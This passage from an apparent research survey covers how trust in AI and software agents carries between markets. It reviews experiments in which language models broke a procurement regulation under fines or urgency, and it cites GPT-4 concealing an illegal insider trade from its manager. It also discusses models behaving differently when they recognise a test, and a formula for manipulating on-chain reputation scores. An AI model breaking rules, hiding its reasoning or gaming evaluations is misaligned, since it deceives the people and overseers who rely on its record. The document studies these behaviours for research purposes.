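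Following a rule that costs money also tests something different in a program than in a person. People find it hard to wait while their money runs down, and Gächter and colleagues found that patient people were more likely to wait. A program feels no impatience, and a single line of code can make it wait at every light. That line need not affect how it handles a buyer's money. In people, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov attribute the link between the tasks to a general respect for norms that participants bring from outside the laboratory. Unless a program's builders have given it something similar, an observer has no reason to expect the same link.

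Finally, an observer cannot use the human base rates for software agents. Similar shares of people followed the rule in several countries, so 55% to 60% is a reasonable starting estimate for a human stranger. A market for software agents has no such stable population, because one company can add a thousand copies of the same seller overnight. If that seller is an opportunist, an estimate based on last week's sellers will be wrong.

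## Experiments with language-model agents when the rules change

Language models fit neither description of a seller in the last section. They have no savings to watch run down at a red light, and their conduct comes from training and the instructions in front of them rather than from a line of code written for the purpose. They are convenient to study because researchers can run the same model many times under rules that differ by one sentence.

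### A rule about certified suppliers

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. A colleague asks the assistant over workplace chat which of five suppliers should provide printer toner. Three suppliers have no environmental certificate, charge between $2,800 and $3,100, and deliver within three days. The other two are certified but charge $5,200 and $5,800 and take at least a week. A note from the legal department mentions a state regulation on purchases above $1,000, and the model complies if it recommends a certified supplier. Without the regulation, models picked a certified supplier in at most 8% of runs, so nearly all the compliance was a response to the rule.

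The note came in several wordings. A command said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers. A notice said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. A third version added that following it was not mandatory. Each wording either left out enforcement or described one of three fines: 2,400 dollars with an audit "unlikely but possible", 4,800 with an audit "possible", or 7,200 with an audit "likely". For their analysis, Okamoto and colleagues took these words to mean probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, giving expected fines of 480, 2,400 and 5,760 dollars. The cheapest certified supplier costs 2,400 dollars more than the cheapest uncertified one, so on average breaking the rule saves money under the small fine, makes no difference under the medium one and loses money under the large one.

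The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model complied under some of these conditions. In the last column, the company's procurement director has also told the assistant that it may use any supplier.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Notice, no fine | Notice, small fine | Notice, small fine, director's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 76 |
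| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 96 | 68 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 | 29 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 64 | 50 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 84 | 72 | 80 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
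| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 19 | 25 |

Each figure comes from at most 25 runs and has a 95% confidence interval about 20 points wide. The difference between 100 and 93 could therefore be chance, but the difference between 100 and 34 is far too large for that.

### Predicting one condition from another

Ten of the twelve models always complied with the command when nobody mentioned a fine. For an observer who has watched one of these ten comply 25 times, the beta estimate that it will comply once the note mentions a small, unlikely fine is 26/27, or 96%. The ten models averaged 86%, with a range of 34% to 100%. All twelve averaged 84%, so knowing about the perfect record improves the forecast by only 2 points. The record doesn't help at all in predicting compliance with the notice that mentions a small fine, where the ten averaged 44% and all twelve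 averaged 45%. The plain command had a pooling effect, much as Market A's payment rule does.

A record from a condition in which the models differ is much more useful. The models' ranking by compliance with the notice when it mentions no fine largely holds when a small fine is added (a rank correlation of 0.84). Their ranking under the command without a fine is unrelated to their ranking under the notice with a small fine (−0.03). Mistral complied slightly less often than Grok under the command (96% against 100%), but far more often under the notice with a small fine (80% against 8%).

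Compliance with the notice and a small fine also predicts the models' ranking under the director's approval fairly well (0.79), but compliance with the plain command does not (−0.19). With only twelve models, these correlations are imprecise, and any below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Qwen is a clear exception to the pattern. It complied 84% of the time before the director's message and 12% after it, so its resistance to one kind of pressure did not carry over to another.

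Okamoto and colleagues conclude that a model's response to wording and fines predicts its behaviour in their later experiments, whereas its benchmark scores and its developer's description of its training do not. This is evidence for stable dispositions, though within a narrow range of situations. All the experiments use one simulated purchasing task rather than several separate systems, always with the same prices and usually with the same toner. Replacing the toner with safety equipment such as hard hats changed compliance by no more than 8 points in almost every condition.

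### Why a small fine can lower compliance

Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A stated fine can make a prohibited act seem like something one may pay to do. Gemini 3 Flash's results fit this explanation closely. Under the command, it complied 100% of the time with no fine, 34% with the small fine, 86% with the medium one and 100% with the large one. Five models still complied every time when the command came with a small fine, although the paper's introduction describes the effect as occurring in all the models.

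This complicates the earlier argument that a record from an unprotected market predicts conduct in a protected one. By that reasoning, a model that obeys without a penalty should also obey with a small one, yet Gemini and Gemma often didn't. The likely reason is that in this experiment, "no fine" meant that the models were told nothing about enforcement. A model told only that the state requires something may act as if a breach would be serious, and then learn from the note that one would cost about 480 dollars on average. An observer therefore needs to know both what the enforcement was and what the agent had been told about it.

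### Wording, colleagues and deadlines

Changing a single verb greatly changed how often some models complied. Grok complied in every run when the note stated that the state "expects" purchasers to use certified suppliers, without mentioning a fine, but in only 8% of runs when the verb was "recommends". GPT-OSS complied fully with both wordings. The same agent could thus behave quite differently in two markets whose rules look equivalent to a human reader.

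News about other offices also affected compliance. With the notice and a small fine, news that another office had just paid a fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. News that the office had broken the rule and escaped an audit lowered compliance in several models, but the drop was statistically significant only for Nemotron and Grok. An agent's compliance record can therefore reflect recent news about others in the source system.

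Deadline pressure reduced compliance the most. When the colleague wrote that the order was urgent and that the certified suppliers would take too long to deliver, every model complied in 9% of runs or fewer, even with the notice and a small fine in place. The models were pooling again, this time on violation. An observer who saw only urgent orders would learn as little from these breaches as from compliance with the plain command, and should be slow to conclude that any of these models generally ignores rules. An extra instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asks restored Qwen's compliance to 100%, but left MiniMax, DeepSeek and Gemma at zero.

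Okamoto and colleagues also continued some conversations for a second turn. DeepSeek, given the extra instruction and a small fine, had recommended a certified supplier in the first turn. When the colleague then reported a manager's order to buy the cheapest option, DeepSeek kept to its recommendation 25% of the time if nobody had pressed it before, and 95% of the time if it had already resisted a manager's wishes. Llama, MiniMax and Mistral showed the same pattern, and GLM partly reversed it. This agrees with the earlier point that keeping a rule under pressure is better evidence than keeping it without pressure. But the model could read its earlier refusal and may have stayed consistent with it, so the result doesn't establish that it would hold firm in a new conversation.

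### Whether stated reasons help an observer

The models usually gave reasons for their recommendations, and a language-model judge classified the reasons in 6,743 violations. In 96% of these violations, the reply mentioned the regulation, the audit or the fine. Most of these replies presented the choice as overriding the rule, while some mentioned the rule and then ignored it.

Such replies show that the agent had taken in the rule, so the breach was not an oversight. They can also give reasons that a log of purchases would not contain, which can help an observer predict what the agent will do. If an agent writes that the uncertified supplier is cheaper even after the fine, an observer can guess that a larger fine would change its recommendation, but a larger fine may not help if the agent writes that the director approved the purchase.

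The judge examined only violations, but an observer looking at an agent's spotless record needs to know why the agent complied. Nobody tested whether Gemini and GPT-OSS gave different reasons under the plain command, which would have been the most useful comparison for predicting what each did once a fine was introduced. The 96% figure also obscures a difference between conditions. Without pressure on the agent, between 7% and 27% of each model's violations made no reference to the rule. Mistral and Qwen, which were among the most compliant models, had the highest overall rates of these silent violations.

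The agents also had no reason to hide anything, since they were advising a colleague who wanted a good price. Okamoto and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade and concealed its reasoning from its manager. In an open market, the buyer is not the seller's colleague and may never see the seller's reasoning. A seller that knows buyers read its reasoning can write whatever makes it look reliable.

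### How agents respond to a partner's record

Language models can also be the observers. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how much they pay to check a partner's work in a game. Four agents each hold the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if one of them submits all four answers correctly. An agent can spend one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong submission eliminates the agent that made it, but if nobody submits in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script, so Chen controls when it is wrong.

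Chen compared each model with a version of it that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
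| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four of the six models checked roughly 60% to 85% less when the partner was reliable. One early mistake eliminated this reduction for Gemini 3.1 Pro and shrank it for Opus and GPT-5.1, but did not change how often Sonnet checked. When the partner failed twice after three good games, Opus went back up to 2.5 checks and Sonnet to 2.9. The counts include checks on all teammates, so part of the reduction may reflect confidence in the whole team.

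The models also differed in which partners they checked after the early mistake. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 7% when it had no memory. Opus and Sonnet checked the whole team again, including agents that had never been wrong. Too much checking was also dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely stopped checking, and 99% of its deaths in the games with an unreliable partner came from rounds in which nobody submitted an answer.

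Both Claude models aimed a larger share of their checks at the partner after consecutive failures than after separated ones. The shares were 57% and 24% for Sonnet, and 53% and 37% for Opus. A beta estimate ignores timing, so two failures in eleven games give the partner a reliability of 10/13, or 77%, whenever they happened. Adding a forgetting factor of 0.9 makes failures in games 1 and 5 count slightly more than failures in games 1 and 2, because game 5 is more recent than game 2. The models' stronger response to consecutive failures is a mistake if failures are independent accidents, but it makes sense if a run of failures suggests a fault that could return.

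Chen varied the partner's record but kept the game, its payoffs and its rules the same, so the experiment did not test a change of setting. The partner's wrong answers were arithmetic errors that gained it nothing, so the models were judging its reliability, not its intentions. The experiment does not show whether they would keep trusting a proven partner in a game where it could profit from a false answer, which is the question a buyer in Market B faces. The samples were also small, with five series of games for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failure.

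### Conduct that stays the same when incentives change

The strongest evidence of stability comes from a game about shared risk. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave each of six players 40 units and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p. An equal split of the target leaves each player with a certain 20 units, while contributing nothing leaves an average of

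40 × (1 − p)

so reaching the target is better for the group only when p is more than one half.

When copies of one model filled all six seats, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. An observer who had watched one of these four at a risk of 10% could have predicted its contributions at 90% almost exactly. Its behavior transferred across a change of incentives, but this is poor evidence of trustworthiness. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero and contributions protected nobody, which resembles the conduct of the seller that ships by fixed routine.

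The models' behavior changed with their instructions, though it had not changed with the incentives. When the researchers told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk, and GPT-5.6 Luna began to contribute little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. This may help explain why the purchasing agents reacted so strongly to fines, since their instructions already told them to be careful with money. The tasks and models also differed, which could account for the stronger reaction. Either way, a buyer would want to know what goal a seller's owner has given it, because a new instruction can make a long, consistent record obsolete.

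The experiment gives another reason to be careful about relying on what agents say. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher expected payoff and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount.

The same conduct could lead to different results depending on an agent's partners. Groups in which each member contributed exactly its share succeeded when all the members were copies of the same model, but often failed when one member was a different model that stopped contributing in the last round. An observer who recorded only whether the group reached its target would count the failure against agents that had behaved just as before. As Huynh and colleagues point out, one also can't tell from success among copies whether a model responds to its partners or follows a fixed rule.

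### Agents in several environments

The Concordia contest comes closer to a set of separate systems. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which 25 teams submitted agents for five text-based environments. The agents haggled over fruit, coordinated which pub to visit, negotiated an alliance between villages, decided whether to join a strike, and took part in a reality show made up of short games. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 hidden ones. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the contest compares the software around the model rather than different models.

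Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests that the teams had fitted the agents to particular situations. Owners of seller agents could likewise fit them to the market in which they earn a reputation. Scores were low in most of the hidden scenarios but reached nearly 90% of the maximum in one.

The ranking also changed when the agents had new partners. Smith and colleagues ranked the entrants by five methods, and one agent came first or second in the hidden scenarios under all of them. When the five best agents and a baseline agent then played one another, that agent came last on Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, and fourth under three other methods. The winner of this final had earlier placed anywhere from second to thirteenth, depending on the method. But the five best agents' earlier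 Elo ratings had differed by at most 26 points, which implies that the highest-rated had only a 54% chance of beating the lowest-rated. Ratings this close cannot predict the order in the next contest, so the new order is weak evidence that the agents' conduct changed.

Other results suggest that evidence about an agent can carry over to new situations. Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it seemed to need, such as persuasion or negotiation, and used part of the data to estimate how well each agent handled each one. For most agents, these profiles predicted scores on the rest of the data better than the agent's average did, although for some they did worse. Evidence therefore carried over best when the observer had described what the new situation required. However, the scores measure success at reaching mutually beneficial outcomes, which takes skill as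 well as good faith, so an agent that keeps every promise but negotiates badly would score low.

Studies with simpler games also find that agents' conduct depends on the game. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers experiments in which older models cooperated readily in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, though not in coordination games, where both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that earlier research found that agents persistently tend to cooperate and also respond to incentives and the language of the prompt.

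### When a model takes the situation for a test

A model that recognises that one of these experiments is a test may behave differently from how it would in a real market. The test is then a separate source system, in which the agent may expect someone to examine everything it does.

The size of this problem depends on how often the agent recognises a test. Suppose an evaluator places ten prepaid test orders with a seller who is equally likely to be reliable or an opportunist. Delivery rates are the same as in Market B, except that opportunists match the reliable sellers' 98% on orders they recognise as tests. The table shows how strongly ten deliveries indicate that the seller is reliable.

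| Share of tests that opportunists recognise | Share of test orders they deliver | Probability that the seller is reliable after ten deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| Half | 69% | 97% |
| 90% | 92% | 65% |
| All | 98% | 50% |

An opportunist that only occasionally recognizes a test does little harm to the record's value, because it fails many of the tests it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes nearly every test, the record is almost worthless. The evaluator also can't tell which row applies, since a seller that passed every test has the same record in all of them.

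A test can also make a model look worse than it would in a real market. If the model treats the scenario as fiction, it may break a rule because it expects no real harm to follow.

Okamoto and colleagues presented their task as an ordinary workplace chat. They write that this suppresses behaviour a model shows only when it detects a test, but they did not compare it with a version that looked like a test. Huynh and colleagues made a comparison that is indirectly relevant. Their standard prompt called the game a collective-risk social dilemma, an obvious sign of an experiment. Replacing that name and the moral wording with neutral terms did not change the pattern of contributions. The pattern did change when they told the model both that it was in a paid experiment and that only its own payoff mattered, so the result can't separate the effect of recognising an experiment from the effect of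 the new goal. Separating them would require keeping the goal, rules and payoffs fixed and varying only the signs of a test.

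## Carrying evidence about an agent into a new system

A buyer in Market B can count a seller's record from Market A at a reduced weight, judge the seller by what it has in common with better-known agents, check the seller's credentials, or place a small order first.

### Discounted records

The simplest method counts each past success or failure as a fraction λ of one seen in the target system. The beta estimate becomes

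estimate = (λs + 1) / (λ(s + f) + 2)

With ten deliveries and no failures, the estimate is 50% if λ is 0, 67% if it is 0.1, and 92% if it is 1. λ works like a forgetting factor, but the discount depends on how much the two systems differ, not on the age of the record.

The formula gives a seller with no record a 50% chance of delivering, but strangers in Market B deliver 69% of their orders. Replacing the 1 with 1.38 corrects this, since 1.38/2 is 69%. With a λ of 0.1, ten deliveries in Market A then give a seller a 79% chance of delivering in Market B. The delivery rates assumed earlier imply 72%, which requires a λ of about 0.02. Ten deliveries in Market A therefore count as about a fifth of one delivery in Market B.

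A failure deserves much more weight than a delivery. One failure in Market A lowers the correct forecast for Market B from 69% to 59%, which requires a weight λ of about 0.33. A buyer that uses the same λ for both will overrate deliveries or underrate failures.

A market operator could estimate λ from sellers that have traded in both markets, by choosing the value that best predicts what they did after moving. Suppose 100 sellers arrive with ten deliveries each from Market A, and 72 of them deliver their first order in Market B. The original formula, which starts from 50%, gives a λ of 0.16. The corrected formula gives only 0.02, because sellers without a record deliver almost as often. The operator therefore has to know how newcomers without a record behave. Even then, 100 sellers are too few for a precise estimate. Their true delivery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 81%, which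 corresponds to a λ between 0 and about 0.12 under the corrected formula.

The estimate can also become inaccurate once buyers use it. If a record from Market A earns a seller prepaid orders in Market B, opportunists have a new reason to build one. Very long records are especially risky because a seller could produce them by trading with accounts it owns. At a λ of 0.1, a thousand cheap deliveries count as a hundred and push the estimate above 99%. A buyer can guard against this by capping the total weight of evidence from other markets.

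If the record includes the terms of each sale, the buyer can weight the sales separately. A delivery in Market A that the customer prepaid while the payment service was down could get a weight of 1, while an ordinary delivery there would get 0.02.

### Stereotypes

A seller without a usable record still has features that a buyer can see, such as who owns it. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, propose that agents learn stereotypes, which are general rules linking partners' visible features to their behaviour. An agent applies these rules to strangers and can share them with other agents. The method is meant to complement other trust models when direct experience and reports are scarce.

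Suppose 70% of the sellers run by registered companies in Market B are reliable, but only 30% of anonymous sellers are. The probability of delivery is then 81% for a company's seller and 57% for an anonymous one. This 24-point difference is much larger than the 3 points that ten deliveries in Market A add. The buyer's own experience gradually replaces the stereotype. After three prepaid deliveries, the probability that the seller is reliable is 97% for the company's seller and 86% for the anonymous one.

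The stereotype is informative because buyers learned it in Market B, from sellers that had already been paid. In Market A, the same two groups would deliver 97.4% and 96.6% of their orders, so buyers would hardly notice a difference. Stereotypes carry evidence from one agent to another within a system, but a stereotype learned in another system has the same weakness as an agent's record from another system.

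Stereotypes also fail when agents can easily copy the features they rely on. If registering a company takes ten minutes, opportunists will register too, and registration will stop predicting trustworthiness.

A stereotype can even cause the bad conduct it predicts. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Şensoy (2014) found that even one player's bias could determine how mutual trust developed, and could prevent cooperation by giving others an incentive to defect. In the earlier example of future business, a seller that could gain 50 by cheating stays honest if its later business is worth 90. If buyers give anonymous sellers only half as much business, that business is worth 45, so an anonymous seller does better to cheat, which confirms the buyers' stereotype.

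Burnett and colleagues also use stereotypes to detect bias in other agents' reports. For example, a buyer might notice that one witness gives anonymous sellers low ratings even when those sellers have delivered to everyone else.

### Shared values

Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, consider past experience futile in unfamiliar situations and propose that agents should instead trust those who share their values. "Futile" is too strong, since a record from Market B is a good guide to a similar market, but a method that needs no record would clearly be useful.

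Their measure of agent A's trust in agent B for a particular action is

trust = |V_A ∩ V_B| − |V_A ⊥ V_B|

V_A and V_B are the values that agents A and B, respectively, consider important for that action. The first term counts the values they share, and the second counts A's values that conflict with at least one of B's.

Suppose a buyer values honest descriptions, prompt delivery, privacy and low prices. A seller values honest descriptions, prompt delivery, tracking its customers, selling their data, and rapid growth. They share two values. One of the buyer's values, privacy, conflicts with the seller's values, so the buyer's trust in the seller is 2 − 1 = 1. The seller's trust in the buyer is 2 − 2 = 0, because tracking customers and selling their data both conflict with the buyer's privacy.

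Chhogyal and colleagues extend the measure to delegation. When the seller chooses a courier for the buyer, a cautious seller counts only the values that all three share, while a bold one also counts values that the courier shares with either the buyer or the seller. Both subtract the number of buyer or seller values that conflict with the courier's. Suppose the buyer values honesty, promptness, privacy and careful packing, and the seller values only honesty and promptness. One courier values promptness, and another values privacy and careful packing. The cautious seller scores the first courier 1 and the second 0, so picks the first, while the bold seller scores them 1 and 2, so picks the second.

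The proposal is formal, with proofs about the measures but no experiments. Its main assumption, which Chhogyal and colleagues acknowledge is strong, is that the agents' values are public. In an open system, a dishonest seller can claim to have the buyer's values. They suggest that the buyer could instead rely on what it believes the seller's values are, but it would have to infer these from the seller's conduct, and the same conduct can fit very different goals.

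Counting values also ignores how much each one matters. A seller that shares five of the buyer's values but sees nothing wrong with keeping a prepayment still scores 4. And some shared values are a reason for distrust. If the buyer and seller both value profit, the measure adds a point, although the desire for profit might lead one to cheat the other.

### Portable reputation under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a blockchain standard meant to let an agent's reputation follow it between organisations. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and defines registries for identity, reputation and validation (independent checks of an agent's work). The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can post a score, with up to two labels for what it measures. A reviewer can revoke a score, but the original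 remains visible.

The standard mainly helps link a record to an agent, since a buyer anywhere can look up the agent's identity and the feedback about it. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which collected data up to 13 May 2026, shows that there is often little to find.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
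| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers that appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with feedback only from such reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for posting a score | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, more than half have no descriptive file, and the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents. On BNB Smart Chain, only 76 reviewers posted all 29,444 feedback records.

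To find coordinated reviewers, the study traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it and grouped wallets with a common source. This evidence is indirect, because unrelated people could receive their first funds from the same place, such as an exchange. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, posting similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

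Among agents with both coordinated and other reviews, the coordinated reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A buyer therefore can't correct for coordinated reviews by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

Manipulating an average takes very little effort. The registry's summary function returns the mean of the scores from whichever reviewers the reader selects, and the standard sets almost no limit on a score's size. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one further rating of

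(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the mean to any target τ. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting scores to 100 would stop this particular trick, but an agent with two ratings that average 85 would still need only one rating of 100 to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain was in a similar position. On Base, such a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent whose payments the study could trace had received 70 cents. These are tiny sums, and the study does not establish that manipulation has led to real losses.

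The standard's designers warn that fake accounts can distort the raw average, and they don't present it as a measure of trust. They expect outside services to decide which reviewers are credible. The study found that the reviewer-rating systems this requires don't yet exist, and that none of the three blockchains has a working validation registry.

Among other changes, the study recommends fixed scales for each label, medians instead of means, and a limit on the influence of wallets funded from the same source. It also recommends that each review refer to a real payment or task. A buyer in Market B might then also be able to tell from the payment whether the seller was paid before it delivered. Linking reviews to payments would not stop a seller from buying its own goods through a second wallet, which costs little more than the transaction fees.

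### Claims, certificates and attestations

Without a usable record, a buyer may have to start from how an agent describes itself. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that agent cards and similar descriptions create the problem that the economist George Akerlof identified in markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad. Buyers in these markets pay only an average price, so good sellers leave or stop trying, and average quality falls further.

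In Mittal's model, some providers have a high probability of doing a task well and others have a low one, and advertising is free. If one advertisement made buyers trust a provider more than another did, every provider would publish it, and it would stop being informative. A reliable provider therefore earns nothing extra for the effort of being reliable, because its advertisement looks like everyone else's.

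Mittal proposes making false claims expensive. A provider would publish its success rate on a named test, with the date, the software version and an expiry date. Buyers could check the claim by setting a task whose answer they already know, or rely on an attestation, a signed statement from an independent party that has tested the agent. This separates good providers from bad ones if passing would cost a bad provider more than it could gain, while a good one could still afford the test. In Mittal's simulation, reliability fell to the level of the worse providers when advertising was free, and stayed near the level of the better ones when passing falsely cost 1.5 times what it gained. He chose all the parameters, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't test it on real agents.

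An attester can be wrong or corrupt. Mittal therefore wants attestations to include enough detail for others to repeat the test, and suggests that attesters deposit money that they lose if an audit contradicts them. Neither measure prevents an attester from choosing a test that favors the provider. A provider can also replace its model after the test, so the old result no longer applies.

The more basic limitation is that such a test measures competence rather than intentions. Mittal mostly considers agents that give wrong answers in good faith, such as one that fluently summarises a contract but confuses which party has to compensate the other. An agent that lacks the skill will tend to fail a good test, but an opportunist in Market B could pass because it is able to obtain and ship a camera, and it may still choose not to ship one.

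Certificates can help establish an agent's identity. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registration system modelled on the Internet's domain names, with three levels of authentication. The basic level verifies the agent's certificates and secures the connection. The next checks public logs for unauthorised changes to the registration, and the highest also checks that the domain name, its records and the certificate's key belong together. A buyer can then be confident that it is dealing with the agent it looked up, but an agent that never delivers could still pass all three levels.

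*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent identity card that separately certifies the developer, the software package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. The card would help a buyer decide whether an agent's old record still applies, because it would show a new owner or a new package. It might not show every change, since a package that calls another company's model can stay the same while that company updates the model. A buyer who knows exactly which software an agent runs also can't tell from that what a language model will do when it has a chance to cheat.

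The InterSAGE design does constrain conduct through permissions. The developer signs a list of them, and each later party, such as the operator, can narrow the list but not widen it. If a shopping agent's permissions do not include making payments, any system that checks them will reject its payments. This is a form of regimentation, which works whatever the agent's intentions are. But the agent can still act badly within its permissions. For example, a seller in Market B needs no special permission to leave a parcel unsent. Zou and colleagues have so far published the design without performance tests or formal security proofs.

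### Three tiers of governance

How much a buyer can learn from credentials and records depends on who sets the rules for both parties. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Provenance, meaning where an agent comes from |
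| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | The shared framework |
| Open environments | No central authority | Verification, or no trust at all |

Under singular governance, a company can move its own agent between departments and keep the full logs, knowing which model and instructions produced them. Under federated governance, members could agree on what counts as a delivery and exchange records that use that definition. In an open environment, organisations distrust agents by default, and each tries to verify what it can and limit the damage from what it can't. Participants can improve this situation by voluntarily adopting common standards, and ERC-8004 is an attempt at such a standard.

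An organisation can misjudge its tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers becomes a multi-agent system when a customer sends an agent instead, and may then face risks its owner did not plan for.

Market A and Market B each resemble a federated system, because each has an operator that sets rules for sellers with different owners. But a seller that moves between them crosses an open boundary unless the operators cooperate. If they do, they can share penalties as well as records. Suppose a seller could gain 50 by cheating and expects future business worth 40 in each market. It would cheat if only one market would expel it, but if both would, it would lose 80 and do better to stay honest. Buyers would be safer, but they could infer less about the seller's disposition from each delivery.

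### Trial orders

A buyer can also gather evidence in the target system by starting with small orders. Suppose that a camera purchase in Market B earns the buyer 10 if the camera arrives and loses the 50 it paid if not. If p is the probability of delivery, the purchase is worthwhile when

10p > 50(1 − p)

which means when p is above 83.3%. Neither a stranger, at 69%, nor the seller with ten deliveries in Market A, at 72%, is a good enough risk. The table shows how the forecast changes if the buyer first places small prepaid orders and they arrive.

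| Trial orders delivered | Stranger | Seller with ten deliveries in Market A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 72% |
| One | 81% | 83.5% |
| Two | 90% | 91% |

The stranger needs two successful trials before the buyer should risk 50, while for the seller from Market A one is barely enough. The old record is weak evidence, but here it saves the buyer a trial. Trials are also fairly cheap. If a trial order costs 5 and the goods are worth their price, the buyer loses an average of 1.55 on the first trial with a stranger.

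These forecasts assume that opportunists cheat on small orders as often as on large ones. But the patient opportunists described earlier deliver small orders, and they needn't lose anything by doing so, because the buyer pays for the goods. Small orders then don't meet Mittal's condition for a useful test, since passing is no harder for the opportunist than for a reliable seller.

A market could make it costly to pass as an honest seller by charging newcomers a fee or requiring them to sell at a loss at first. Suppose an honest seller expects to earn 90 from later business, and an opportunist plans to take 50 and leave. An entry cost of 60 leaves the honest seller 30 ahead and the opportunist 10 behind. But it also keeps out an honest seller that expects to earn only 40, and it doesn't deter an opportunist that hopes to take 120. The fee or initial loss selects for sellers that expect to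 stay, whether or not they would keep their word if they were leaving.

The buyer can limit its losses by increasing its orders gradually and never prepaying more than the value of the future business the seller would lose by cheating. For anything larger, it can insist on an escrow like Market A's.
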